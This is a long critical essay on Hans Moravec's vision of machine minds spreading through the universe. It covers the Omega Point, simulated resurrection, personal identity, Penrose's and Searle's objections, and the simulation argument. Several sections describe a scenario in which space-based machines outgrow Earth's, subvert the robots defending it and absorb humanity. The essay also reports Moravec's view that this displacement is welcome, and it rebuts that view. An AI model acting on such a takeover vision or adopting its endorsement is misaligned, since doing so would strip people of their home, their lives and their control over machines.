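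Moravec compared these worlds to a library that contains every possible book. A short phrase describes the whole library, so it contains almost no information. To find a particular book, a reader has to choose its first letter, then its second, and so on, which takes as much effort as writing it. Moravec proposed that a world similarly stands out because minds inside it perceive and appreciate it. But he thought a few humans on one small planet could hardly do this for a visible universe 10⁴⁰ times as massive as themselves.

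Moravec found minds large enough for the task in the work of the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler. They predicted that gravity would one day stop the expansion of the universe and pull everything back together in a "big crunch". By then, intelligence descended from humans would have spread everywhere and formed a single mind. It might store itself in the radiation that fills space. As the universe shrank, this radiation would become hotter and vibrate faster, so the mind would think faster and have more wave patterns for storing its memories.

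The mind could then have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. If it performs k/t operations a second when t seconds remain, where k is a constant, it will perform k ln 2 operations in the first half of the remaining time, the same number in the next half of what remains, and so on without end. Barrow and Tipler calculated that the mind could perform more operations in each of these intervals than in the one before. They called the final state the Omega Point, a term borrowed from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. In that state the mind would have enough time and information to recreate every moment of the past. According to Moravec, they suggested that this last act of self-interpretation makes our universe real.

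Tipler and Barrow expected the mind to get energy by making the universe collapse unevenly. It would also have to prevent event horizons, which are boundaries that signals cannot cross, from cutting its parts off from one another. The collapse would shrink distances towards zero, which would solve the communication problem of a universe-sized mind, but only if the mind could steer the collapse of the entire universe.

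Most of the thinking would take place in conditions that no accepted theory describes. *The Tiplerian Scenario* places the resurrection of everyone who has ever lived between 10^(−10¹⁰) and 10^(−10¹²³) seconds before the universe ends. Known physics stops being reliable at about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. In a defence of the theory, which Horgan published in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Tipler wrote that almost all the computation would happen when the universe was smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Nobody knows whether a computer, or even a distance, can exist at that scale.

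### The discovery of accelerating expansion

The Omega Point requires the universe to collapse. According to a column in the magazine Analog, cosmologists before the late 1990s assumed that empty space contained no net energy and that gravity was gradually slowing the expansion. To test this, they measured the distances of very remote galaxies using Type Ia supernovas, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate. Comparing a supernova's true and apparent brightness gives its distance, and the stretching of its light shows how much the universe has expanded since it exploded.

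In July 1997, early results suggested that the universe's expansion had slowed very little over eight billion years and would continue forever. The writer Damien Broderick announced them to a mailing list under the title *Dyson 1, Tipler 0*. The physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that life could last forever in an expanding universe by thinking ever more slowly as it cooled. In 1998, two teams found that distant supernovas were fainter than they would be even if the universe were expanding at a constant rate. This meant the expansion was speeding up, and physicists now call the cause dark energy. Moravec's *Robot* appeared later that year.

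Tipler kept his theory after the supernova results. *Colonising the Galaxies* quotes his earlier statement in *The Physics of Immortality* that he did not even believe in the Omega Point and that only its theoretical beauty supported it. After the results, he wrote that "the known physical laws leave me no choice" but to accept it, in a passage that Hal Finney quoted in January 2000. Tipler relied on a calculation by Stephen Hawking, which implied that black holes destroy information as they evaporate. This would happen in a universe that expanded forever, and it would break a basic rule of quantum mechanics, so Tipler concluded that the universe must collapse before its black holes evaporated. But many physicists now think that evaporating black holes preserve information, in which case endless expansion would not break that rule.

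The universe's accelerating expansion also limits the bubble of Mind. If dark energy stays constant, even a signal sent today at the speed of light can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 16 billion light years away. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, so less than 5 per cent of its volume is still within reach. The galaxies that the bubble did reach would later move too far apart to exchange messages unless gravity held them together, and Moravec's single cosmic mind would split into permanently isolated parts.

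In a message of October 1999, Anders Sandberg called the universe's accelerating expansion "really bad news". Bradbury (1999) answered him in *Humpty Dumpty Sat on a Wall*, but was not yet convinced that the acceleration was real. If it is, Dyson's plan fails as well as Tipler's, because an accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero. Constant dark energy would leave a faint background temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Erasing a bit at that temperature always takes some energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite amount of thought. The supply would still last a very long time, since the energy in one kilogram of matter is enough for about 4 × 10⁶⁹ erasures.

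Dark energy may not be constant. In March 2025, researchers combined galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, on a telescope in Arizona, with measurements of supernovas and the background radiation left over from the early universe. The data favoured dark energy that weakens over time, by between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations depending on the set of supernovas used. Physicists usually require five for a discovery, and a new calibration of one supernova survey later that year lowered the highest figure from 4.2 to 3.2. If dark energy fades, the bubble of machine minds could reach many more galaxies and keep them in contact for longer. Fading dark energy alone would not make the universe collapse.

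## What happens to Earth and its people

Moravec's laws reserve Earth for humans while machines take the rest of the universe, but he expected this arrangement to end. In *The Senses Have no Future*, he wrote that the robots defending Earth would be "helpless against a wave that subverts their very substance".

In the 1995 interview with Platt, Moravec said he expected machines in space to surpass the ones on Earth and then want the planet for themselves. He did not think humanity would "last long under these conditions", though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless". The machines would be so far ahead that people would not understand what had happened to them.

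*Robot* sets a similar limit. Moravec writes in his synopsis of the book that tame machines could support people "for a while" and humans can probably arrange a comfortable retirement "before we fade away". Case (2000), reviewing the book for mathematicians in *Progress in Robotics*, took it to mean that robots would inherit the earth as well as the sun, the moon and the stars.

The defence fails partly because the laws that keep Earth safe also slow its machines down. The defenders are also made of matter that the cyberspace can use. The defence might stop missiles or invading robots, but it would be little help against an attack that rebuilt the defenders from within. Since Exes settle the space around Earth long before the bubble forms, the attack could begin close by.

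The cyberspace as a whole would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, but competing Exes would each decide for themselves. Earth has roughly 2,500 times the mass of the entire asteroid belt, so an Ex from the belt that seized it would gain an enormous advantage over its neighbours. Earth would be safe only if every strong Ex honoured an agreement to leave it alone, and no authority in Moravec's version of space could enforce one.

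### Life as a memory

Moravec offered people a possible future inside the machines' minds instead of a lasting reserve. The machines' cyberspace could hold far more information than the matter it replaced, so they could record whatever interested them and keep the recordings running. He argued that the recorded people would be safer than before, because powerful minds would value them as parts of themselves.

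On his figures, storing the world's population would use only a tiny fraction of the solar system's capacity. But he also told Platt that the machines could recreate civilisation "down to the atomic level", which would take far more storage. If it takes 100 bits to describe each of Earth's 10⁵⁰ atoms, the record needs 10⁵² bits, about as much as all the planets, moons and asteroids could hold at 100 atoms per bit. Moravec hoped for much denser storage, and he suggested compressing the data to leave out redundant detail that "isn't important".

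The machines would decide what was important. Moravec's 1986 essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes a superintelligence that reads a complete description of a person and works out how that person's life would continue. It doesn't have to be accurate, and may skip the boring parts, lump together alternatives it doesn't care to distinguish, or choose an ending and reason backwards to what must have come before. Moravec noted that novelists do the same with their characters, except that this character has feelings and seems as real to itself as anyone does.

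Moravec gave the people in these simulations no rights and no say in what happened to them, but he asked whether someone might escape "from a bit role in a cyber deity's thoughts" and live independently. That person would enter the market for memory and processing time, where competition would push them to replace their human mind piece by piece.

Moravec was also unsure how often the machines would think about people. *Pigs in Cyberspace* compares human concerns, as future minds would see them, to those of bacteria. He expected a cyberbeing to recall a human event only occasionally, but it would be so powerful that a tiny share of its attention could replay all of history many times. People recalled this way would live through the same years again, unlike the people of an absorbed Earth, who would have a future in a simulation that kept running.

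### Rebuilding the dead

The bubble could copy living people by examining them, but it would have to reconstruct the dead from the traces they left. Moravec expected minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" to gather clues from the whole solar system and work out the past in microscopic detail. The writer Ed Regis, quoted in a post in The New Atlantis, used Isaac Newton as an example and reported that Moravec had devised such a scenario by the time he wrote *Mind Children*.

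The mathematician Roger Penrose attacked the idea in his 1990 review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. Moravec had argued that computers already predict the motions of planets and spacecraft, so future computers could "retrodict" the past by running the equations of physics backwards. Penrose called this "a total misconception". He said that no increase in computer power could make it possible, and that nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough.

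Moravec was right that, in principle, someone with a complete and exact description of the present could use the basic laws of physics to work out the past. But small errors grow very quickly. Suppose each collision between air molecules multiplies an error in their positions by 100, a cautious figure. An error of 10⁻³⁵ metres, far smaller than anything physicists can measure, would grow to the size of a molecule after about 13 collisions, which take two billionths of a second in ordinary air.

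The description would also be incomplete, because some of the evidence has left Earth as radiation. Earth sends about 10³⁷ infrared photons into space every second. Light that left when Newton died in 1727 is now about 300 light years away, and a bubble that grows more slowly than light can never catch it. The heat from his body warmed the air around him, mixed with heat from other sources and eventually radiated into space too. Physics may preserve the information, but it would be scattered across photons that nobody can collect.

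The forum essay *Resurrection through simulation* answers both objections by giving up on exact reversal. It accepts that tracing every atom and escaped photon would take ridiculous amounts of computation, but argues that a good algorithm would avoid brute force. Specifying one mind takes a tiny fraction of the data needed to specify the planet. An AI could start with what it already knows about the past, simulate the likely paths that fit, and fill in the missing details.

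This would produce a plausible person, which is easier than recovering the actual one. Moravec put the human mind at 10¹⁵ bits. If letters, genes and other records somehow determined 99.9 per cent of Newton's mind, a trillion bits would still be missing. If those bits were independent, 2 to the power of a trillion different minds would fit the evidence equally well. Many would differ only trivially, but others would have different private memories. Newton also left an unusual number of papers, whereas most people who have ever lived left no record with their name on it.

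Later supporters of resurrection have tried to work around the missing data. *You Only Live Twice* considers adding randomness to simulated life histories and cooperating across parallel universes, so that a person whom one world fails to recreate might appear in another. It also recommends that people keep collecting data about themselves. Turchin's talk *You only live twice* lists the same precaution alongside freezing bodies and preserving slices of brain in plastic.

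Moravec had proposed a more thorough version in 1986, a computer worn like glasses that would watch and listen through the prime of someone's life. It would learn to anticipate their every response, fool their friends on the telephone, and take over in a mechanical body when they died. Penrose objected to the assumption that a machine could acquire a person's identity merely by collecting information about them. Even if it could, the computer would learn mostly from what the person said and did, and could miss what they kept to themselves.

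### When a copy counts as the same person

Whether any of these methods would save a person depends on what a person is. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec contrasted two answers. Under body identity, a person is defined by the stuff of the body and survives only if that stuff continues. Under pattern identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and the rest is "mere jelly", so the person survives if the process continues.

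He illustrated the difference with a matter transmitter, a machine from science fiction. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. On the body view, the machine kills the traveller and creates an impostor, while on the pattern view the traveller moves along the beam and arrives safely. Moravec said that if two receivers pick up the signal, both duplicates are the traveller. He compared them to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message no matter how many books it appears in.

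Unlike sentences, people go on changing, so two duplicates gradually become two people. Moravec therefore accepted that destroying one of them immediately would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder. By this rule, the bubble would have to take each body apart as soon as it finished the copy to avoid killing anyone. If it copied everyone on Earth and dismantled the originals a year later, it would kill billions of people who had lived a year that their copies had not.

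The rule is harder to apply to the dead. Moravec said that a message becomes a different one when someone changes it "in a significant manner", but he did not say how much of a life could change before it became someone else's. A Newton with the right theories and an invented childhood might count as a damaged copy or as a new person. Moravec also expected "completely fictionalized" replays of human lives, and by his test the people in them would be new people who shared the originals' names.

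A good argument for pattern identity is that the body replaces much of its material over a lifetime, so a person cannot simply be a fixed collection of atoms. A defender of body identity can answer that this replacement is gradual and the body keeps working throughout, whereas the transmitter preserves only information.

The comparison with a message also leaves out people's concern about what will happen to them next, because a message has no experiences to look forward to or fear. Suppose a traveller who will be duplicated learns that one receiver is in a comfortable hotel and the other in a torture chamber. Under pattern identity, both duplicates will be the traveller, yet nobody will have both experiences. Someone might reply that survival means no more than having a successor with the right memories and character. On that view, absorption by the bubble could be a real form of survival,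 but for anyone who rejects it, Moravec's simulated Earth contains copies of its dead inhabitants.

### Worlds that need no computer

At the end of the 1986 essay, Moravec raised the possibility that if a complete description of a person already implies everything the person will go on to think and feel, perhaps those experiences exist even if no one runs the simulation. He wrote that he was "not prepared to take it any further for now", but he developed the idea twelve years later in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*.

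Moravec began with the fact that the same simulation can run on very different machines. It can run slowly or quickly, store its numbers in binary or Roman numerals, and stop for a century between steps. Its inhabitants would notice none of this. An outsider needs a way to translate the machine's states into a picture of the simulated world, and the translation can be as complicated as we like. In the extreme case, the machine can be a ticking clock. The outsider keeps a book that describes the simulated world moment by moment, and turns a page at each tick.

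But then the clock is unnecessary, since the outsider could read the book at any speed. Moravec concluded that the simulated world either doesn't exist or exists without any machine to run it. He chose the second, which he traced to Plato's belief that mathematical objects are real. On this view, every possible world exists in the way that numbers do, computers only let us look at some of them, and the physical world is the one that happens to contain us.

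One could also take the clock as evidence that the translation has gone too far. All the information about the simulated world is in the book, and the clock would have ticked the same way whatever the book contained. In a working simulation, each state of the machine produces the next, and a change in one part leads to the right changes elsewhere. If a simulation needs this kind of causal structure, a clock or a rock does not qualify. Moravec answered that a book could also respond to changes, as old teaching texts did by sending readers to different pages based on their answers. But a book covering every possible change would be unimaginably large, and someone would still have had to work out its contents.

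If Moravec is right, Earth's people hardly need the expanding bubble of machine minds to preserve them. He wrote that a dying person's consciousness always continues in some possible world, perhaps in the mind of a superintelligent successor or in a dreamlike place with its own rules. By this argument, people would survive even if the machines destroyed Earth and recorded nothing, so their survival would not depend on how careful the machines were.

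### Suffering in a sealed simulation

Moravec drew another conclusion from the essay and called it disturbing. If every possible world already exists, so does all the suffering in those worlds. Someone who builds a detailed simulation of people in agony has not created their pain, and "authors merely look on". He therefore thought such a person was not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes unhappy characters.

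He still thought people should avoid cruelty in everyday life, because its effects spread and cannot be undone, and the person who commits it has to live in the resulting world. A sealed simulation has few such effects. Watching one might corrupt people, and a tortured mind might escape into the data networks and take revenge. Without these dangers, the simulation would be in the same moral category as a video game.

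The conclusion follows if nothing anyone does can change the total amount of suffering. But Moravec applied it to "secure physical enclosures" as well as to computers. By that reasoning, a jailer who tortured a prisoner in a sealed cellar, with no possibility of escape, and then erased his own memory of it would also have done nothing worse than write a sad story. Most people would sooner give up the theory than accept this. Sealing the cellar protects the jailer from the consequences but doesn't help the prisoner, who is, in Moravec's own view, just as real.

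If running a painful simulation adds no pain to the world, then running a happy one also adds no happiness, and the machines would not benefit the people of Earth by keeping them alive in one. Moravec could not consistently offer this preservation as a comfort while treating simulated torture as unimportant.

*You Only Live Twice* takes the danger more seriously. It discusses "mindcrime", meaning harm to minds inside a computation, as an ethical problem for any project to resurrect the dead. A faithful replay of history would include every famine and war, and Moravec expected astronomically many replays. The paper suggests blunting the worst experiences, which would make the replay kinder but less accurate. A person who had never felt the worst hours of their life might no longer be quite the same person. The paper also considers people who do not want to come back, whom Moravec's essays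 ignore.

### Would anyone be there?

All of this assumes that a simulated person is conscious. In his review, Penrose complained that Moravec treated this as almost a foregone conclusion and did not tell readers that it was controversial. Penrose described three positions on the question, including his own and one the philosopher John Searle had defended, which lead to very different versions of Moravec's future.

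| Position | Could computers do everything people do? | Would simulated people be conscious? | Result for Moravec's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation produces consciousness (Moravec) | Yes | Yes | People could live on inside the machines |
| Computers can copy the brain's behaviour but not its awareness (Searle) | Yes | No | The bubble spreads, and simulated Earth has no one in it |
| The brain does something that no present kind of computer can do (Penrose) | No | No | Computers never become able to replace people |

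Penrose thought that if Searle was right and people followed Moravec anyway, conscious beings on this planet would have surrendered to "insentient robots". He found the uploading operation "horrific" because, as the surgeon removed more of the brain, less of the patient would remain to notice what was missing, and the patient could lose awareness without complaining.

That danger is greatest if Searle is right, because the patient would then never report a difference. On Penrose's theory, no computer program could fully imitate the brain, so the surgeon should eventually see the program's output diverge from the living tissue's. The difference might be too subtle to notice in one small area, but it should show by the time the program has to do the work of the whole brain.

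Penrose had set out his theory in *The Emperor's New Mind*. In a journal summary of the book, Penrose (1990) argued that the laws of physics leave room for processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably in an area where present theory has an important gap. He relied partly on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose believed that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and so cannot be following such rules. A common reply is that mathematicians make mistakes and cannot prove that their own reasoning is consistent.

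Even if Penrose is right about the brain, his theory would not permanently rule out Moravec's machines. Penrose allowed that a device could reproduce consciousness if it used the same physical process as the brain. Exes that can rebuild matter at the finest scale might learn to use that process too.

Moravec responded to his critic Roger Penrose in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992) and reviewed Penrose's next book on the subject in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). His fullest answer to the fear that machines would lack consciousness is in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*. He argued there that any mechanism, including a human brain, can be described as a mindless device, and that some can also be described as minds. When a robot behaves as if it has beliefs and feelings, it is usually more useful to treat it as having them. An engineer repairing the robot may instead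 treat it as a mindless device, as a surgeon does with a patient.

This gives people a way to deal with a robot, but Penrose had asked whether the robot feels anything. Moravec claimed that the conscious part of the mind does only a millionth of the brain's computing, and Penrose had also asked why that part should be aware and the rest not. In the 1998 essay, Moravec suggested that consciousness is a story the brain tells about itself. Early humans evolved the ability to describe one another's moods and motives, and at some point they began to describe their own. This could explain why people talk about a small part of what their brains do, but not why telling the story should feel like anything.

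The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* and two similar books in The New York Times on 3 January 1999. According to Tech Monitor, he criticised all three for relying too heavily on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a human's. He also objected that their authors expected people to build conscious machines while knowing almost nothing about how brains produce consciousness.

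McGinn called Searle's "Chinese Room" a devastating argument against machine understanding. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, producing sensible replies without understanding a word. Moravec's *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* called the argument absurd. He estimated that the person would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. At one step a second, that is about 1.6 trillion steps, within a factor of ten of his estimate for the brain. He argued that the person would be just one part of a vast paper machine, and that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper. He made the same complaint about Searle himself in his *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*.

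This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that the room cannot understand Chinese because the person inside does not, since no single neuron understands Chinese either. But it shows only that understanding could be in the pattern, and it does not answer McGinn's point about ignorance. Moravec cited growing evidence that patterns of activity in the nervous system encode sensations and thoughts. Searle could accept all of this evidence and still hold that the patterns produce awareness only in living tissue.

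In the same letter, Moravec said he found an objection by the philosopher Hilary Putnam more interesting. If interpreting a pattern in the right way is enough to find a mind, then the jostling particles of a rock must contain minds too. Putnam thought this impossible and rejected the reasoning that led to it. Moravec accepted that rocks contain minds and explored the consequences in the last chapter of *Robot*, which McGinn called "bizarre and incomprehensible". This view greatly weakens his answer to Searle, because if every rock contains a mind that understands Chinese, it means little to say that the paper machine contains one too.

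### Are we already simulated?

If future minds replay human history many times, most of the people who experience a given moment will be in replays. Moravec concluded in 1992 that the present moment "almost certainly is" a replay. When Platt raised the possibility three years later, Moravec replied that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible". Platt concluded from this that the human race was almost certainly extinct already.

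Bostrom gave this reasoning a more careful form in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He argued that at least one of these propositions is very likely to be true:

- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become able to run detailed simulations of their ancestors.
- Almost none of those that can run such simulations want to run many of them.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

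The argument rests on a simple fraction. Let p be the proportion of civilisations like ours that go on to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of complete histories that each of these simulates. If every history has about the same number of people, the proportion of people who live in simulations is

pN / (pN + 1)

If one civilisation in a million runs such simulations, and each of these runs a billion, then pN is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. If only one in a trillion does so, pN is 0.001 and the proportion falls to about 0.1 per cent. A large N therefore doesn't guarantee that most people are simulated, because p might be small enough to offset it. Bostrom did not claim to know which of the three propositions was true, and he stated his assumption that a computer could be conscious. If Searle or Penrose is right that it could not, no one who has experiences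 is living in a computer simulation of the kind Bostrom described.

Moravec's stronger conclusion, that we are almost certainly simulated, assumed that our descendants would be able to replay history and would occasionally want to. Yet he told Platt only that his forecast was "at least 50 percent probable". If there is a 50 per cent chance that the forecast is wrong and that nobody ever runs the replays, there may be a 50 per cent chance that the present is the original. He would have needed to be almost certain about the next few centuries to justify his conclusion.

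His later philosophy also fits badly with the calculation. In 1998 he argued that all possible worlds exist whether or not a machine runs them, and that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest world that could produce us. On that view, the number of replays that future minds choose to run should not matter much. Counting them makes sense only if each replay adds to the number of people who have an experience. But then anyone who replays a painful life adds another person in pain rather than just observing the original.

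## Why Moravec thought this a good outcome

Moravec expected machines to take over Earth and still thought the future he described was good. When Platt said they would cause humanity's demise, he replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He never gave his reasons as a single argument, but the same claims recur in his books and interviews. He believed the machines are our children and will carry on our goals and values. He thought nobody could prevent their arrival, and that biological humans would eventually meet a disaster they could not survive. He also expected new kinds of mind to have more interesting lives than ours, and did not think the people they replaced would really be lost.

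In the synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec says only that he is "not as alarmed as many" by the possibility that machines will displace people from existence. The statement that displacement by robots is "the best thing we could hope for" is Platt's summary of his view, though a list of questions for Moravec on the essayist Gwern's website attributes the words to Moravec himself.

### The machines as our children

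Moravec says in the synopsis that he is calm because he sees the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He considers them, like earlier generations of children, humanity's best hope for a long-term future, so he thinks people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

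This claim does not depend on genes. In *Moravec's Mind Age*, a review of the manuscript that preceded *Robot*, Easton (1997) gave the reasoning that our minds make us distinctively human, so the children of our minds are our children in the more important sense. Adoptive parents would agree that genes are not essential, and Moravec had two stepchildren. But an adopted child has a human brain and body and will experience hunger, friendship and grief without anyone having designed it to, whereas a machine has only what its makers and its experience give it.

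In an interview with Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, one of Moravec's fiercest critics, argued that every person is the result of an individual history, so a machine with a different history can never be a human being, however closely it resembles one. Children's histories also differ from their parents', but children, unlike an Ex that develops in the asteroid belt, grow up among people and in human bodies.

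Parents usually love their children and hope that their children will love them. Moravec told Blair that love would come naturally to a robot built to serve someone, because it would estimate what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make the owner happier. A research division in space has no owner to please, and once it becomes an Ex it has no reason to think about people. Most of the robots that love us stay on Earth, where the bubble absorbs them and their owners.

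Exes who were once human have a better claim to be our heirs, since they start with human memories and attachments. But Moravec expected older Exes to absorb many of them soon after they arrived, so the machines least like us would be the most likely to inherit the universe.

Moravec also wanted to keep the machines on Earth as contented servants without a vote, which is hard to reconcile with calling machines our children. He could answer that the servants and the heirs are different machines. In the synopsis, he compares the tame ones to grown children whom their parents can persuade to look after them. But a grown child can refuse, and Moravec would build his machines so that they never wanted to. We have no duty to make way for machines if they are products built to serve us. If they are our children in a sense that creates such a duty, we also owe them the freedom to choose their own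 lives.

Moravec's argument also raises a problem of consent. When Platt asked about people who did not love "the rolling boulder of progress", Moravec said that they would get used to it, and that nobody would force the change on them. Customers would decide whether to buy a robot that cleaned the house, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious. But customers who bought these robots would be consenting to a series of useful appliances, not to letting the appliances' descendants take the planet. Those descendants would also displace people who had never bought a robot, whereas a couple who decide to have a child do not remove their neighbours from the world.

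The comparison with generations is weakest on what happens to the parents. People die of age or illness whether or not they have children. Moravec's retired humans would have robot physicians who could rebuild them from fragments, but their biological lives would end because the machines wanted Earth for themselves.

Parents who stop working do not owe it to their children to disappear. Moravec expected that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. If people had to disappear once they could no longer contribute, their retirement would end almost as soon as it began. Moravec's comparison of robots to our children gives more support to an arrangement in which the children take the rest of the universe and the parents keep their home. His proposed laws for Earth were meant to secure this arrangement, but he did not expect it to last.

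### Shared goals and values

The publisher's description of *Robot*, reprinted on AbeBooks, quotes Moravec's claim that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". He explained to Platt that robots would learn everything they knew from people, so "their goals and their methods will be imitations of ours". In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines of the 1980s to newborns that needed constant parental attention.

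However, a machine can learn what people value without valuing it too. Moravec described to Platt a robot that decides to be careful with an object because its owner values the object and would be angry if it broke. The robot is careful in order to avoid the owner's anger. If the owner disappeared, the robot could still know what the object had meant to them and have no reason to protect it.

Any values the machines did hold would have to survive very many redesigns. If each redesign preserved 99 per cent of them, 37 per cent would remain after a hundred redesigns and about 0.004 per cent after a thousand. Values can't be counted like this, so the figures show only how quickly small losses build up. An Ex's constitution would slow the loss, but competition would also favour some constitutions over others. In *After Life*, Moravec had looked forward to a culture that could "break free of its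 limiting Darwinian roots", but in his later account of space, minds again survive or die out by selection.

Moravec also admitted that he could not see very far into this future. His synopsis of *Robot* calls extrapolation, analogy and reason "totally inadequate" for the purpose. If nobody can foresee what the wild intelligences will want, we can't be confident that they will share our goals.

Moravec might answer that the machines need not share all our values. People do not expect their great-grandchildren to share all their opinions, and some moral change is improvement. But it matters a great deal which values the machines keep, because machines that kept our curiosity and ambition but lost our kindness would be terrible successors even though they shared many of our values.

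### What inevitability can justify

In the synopsis, Moravec calls the development of intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He reasons that every technical step will benefit the people who invent, manufacture and use the machines, so someone will always take the next one.

Penrose (1990), in *Matter Over Mind*, his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, wrote that readers browbeaten into believing that all thought is computation come to feel they have no alternative but to follow AI's proponents to the point where people must surrender their superiority to robots. Penrose rejected the belief that all thought is computation. Others accepted that machines could think but doubted that people had to build such a future.

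Killheffer (1999) had cheered for the chess computer Deep Blue when it beat Garry Kasparov, and he expected to enjoy Moravec's *Robot* and a similar book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But he complained that Kurzweil relied too heavily on inevitability and gave too little credit to human choice, and he found similar problems in Moravec. He asked, "Why would we ever choose a future like this?"

Weizenbaum (1990), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, gave examples of people who had refused a technology. Biologists had agreed to a moratorium on genetic engineering, and he credited a tiny number of protesters with stopping construction of new nuclear power plants in the United States for 15 or 20 years. He thought people made themselves powerless by believing they were. But the biologists' moratorium was temporary, and a power plant is much easier to watch than a computer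 program. His examples show that people can hold back a useful technology for a time, but not that every country could do so indefinitely.

Moravec's reasoning does not make the whole sequence inevitable. Customers would gain from a robot that cleans and learns, and companies from one that designs better products. No human customer gains when the Exes absorb Earth, which happens in his account because people can no longer prevent it. Between these stages, voters decide whether companies and former humans may settle in space beyond anyone's control, and Moravec gave no reason why voters would have to allow it.

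Even an inevitable outcome need not be good. Death is inevitable, but Moravec complained in *Mind Children* that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". Knowing that something will happen gives people a reason to prepare for it and make it less harmful, as his pensions and laws were meant to do, but does not by itself give them a reason to welcome it.

Moravec was not consistent about how much people could influence the future. In *Mind Children*, he borrowed the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of evolution as a blind watchmaker, and argued that humans now had enough foresight to guide the watchmaker's hand. Seven years later, he compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a boulder. Yet his advice to bow out makes sense only if people have a choice.

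In the *Wired* interview, Moravec rejected reversing the development of technology because "most of us would starve". He then recommended that people speed up their own evolution to catch up with their machines. He did not consider the alternatives of slowing down, or of stopping at machines that could do the necessary work but not take over.

### Disasters that humans could not survive

Moravec also gave Platt a practical reason to replace biological humanity. Earth might become uninhabitable because of a huge change in climate, an unstable sun, incurable diseases, or a large meteor or comet impact. "Sooner or later," he said, "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." People who had fundamentally changed themselves could survive such events.

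Moravec was right about the very long run. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and in about a billion years it will probably make Earth too hot for oceans. But an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs strikes only about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in the next thousand years is about one in 100,000. Moravec expected machines to start settling space around 2100, and did not think humanity would last long once the machines there had overtaken those on Earth. If he was right about that, sending machines into space is far more likely to end biological humanity than an asteroid is.

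War and disease are nearer dangers, and a stronger reason to want help from intelligent machines. But people could protect themselves without handing over Earth. Machines that remained under human law could also cure diseases and deflect asteroids, and people could live on several planets so that no single disaster would kill them all.

Moravec's remedy saves humanity only if the machines count as humanity. If a comet killed everyone and unrelated aliens later settled the planet, nobody would say the human race had survived. His argument from disaster therefore depends on his claim that the machines are our children.

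The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had accepted a similar fate in a 1962 essay. Killheffer quotes him as asking why we should expect our species to be immortal when no individual is. This is a good reason to expect humanity to end eventually, but not to stop trying to prolong its survival, just as doctors still treat patients who will someday die. In 1972 Clarke suggested a milder outcome, in which people lived on an Eden-like Earth while the machines' culture developed separately.

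### More interesting stories

In the *Wired* interview, Moravec remarked that the human form "clearly isn't designed to be a scientist". He said that our mental capacity is very limited and that our brains begin to deteriorate just as we start to work things out. He also asked whether anyone wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He thought that people had already played out most of the interesting possibilities in human relationships. He saw life as "a set of stories" and thought that greater minds would have far better ones.

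Human life looks repetitive to someone who surveys thousands of years of it at once, but not to the people living it. Although billions of people have fallen in love before her, a woman who does so for the first time is not bored, because she is living the experience rather than watching it and has not lived through theirs.

If variety is valuable, humans also contribute to it. Replacing them with new kinds of mind would add many possibilities but remove one that already exists. The machines could use almost all the matter in the solar system and still leave one planet for humans. So although Moravec's argument is a good reason to create new minds, it does little to justify letting them displace humans.

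It is also unclear how much variety competition would allow. Killheffer noticed that Moravec described relations among superintelligent machines in terms of contemporary corporate politics. Much of what the Exes do, such as trading, merging and taking over weaker rivals, is what companies already do.

Platt suspected that Moravec liked radical change because he was very intelligent and easily bored by the everyday world. Moravec joked that perhaps his endorphins had been "misadjusted early on in life". He had also told Blair that as a child he was very disappointed to realise he was not a robot. These facts suggest that his boredom with human life came partly from his temperament. This does not make his argument wrong, but someone else's boredom is a weak reason to end a life that most people enjoy.

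### The people who are replaced

Moravec's last reason was that machines might resurrect the dead. He told Platt that in the long term robots were "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are". His wife was a biblical scholar, and he said his ideas about resurrection had come to resemble those of early theologians in some ways. As far as science can tell, everyone who dies today is lost, so even a small chance of return would be an improvement. This prospect is attractive to anyone who accepts that a simulated copy would be the same person.

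Moravec expected the machines to preserve us because doing so would take very few of their resources and because they would be curious about their own past, as we are about the origins of life on Earth. But they could be curious about us without caring about our welfare, just as biologists study bacteria with great interest and do not try to give them good lives. A machine that wanted to understand its ancestors could store a record of them without simulating their lives, or could simulate only their wars.

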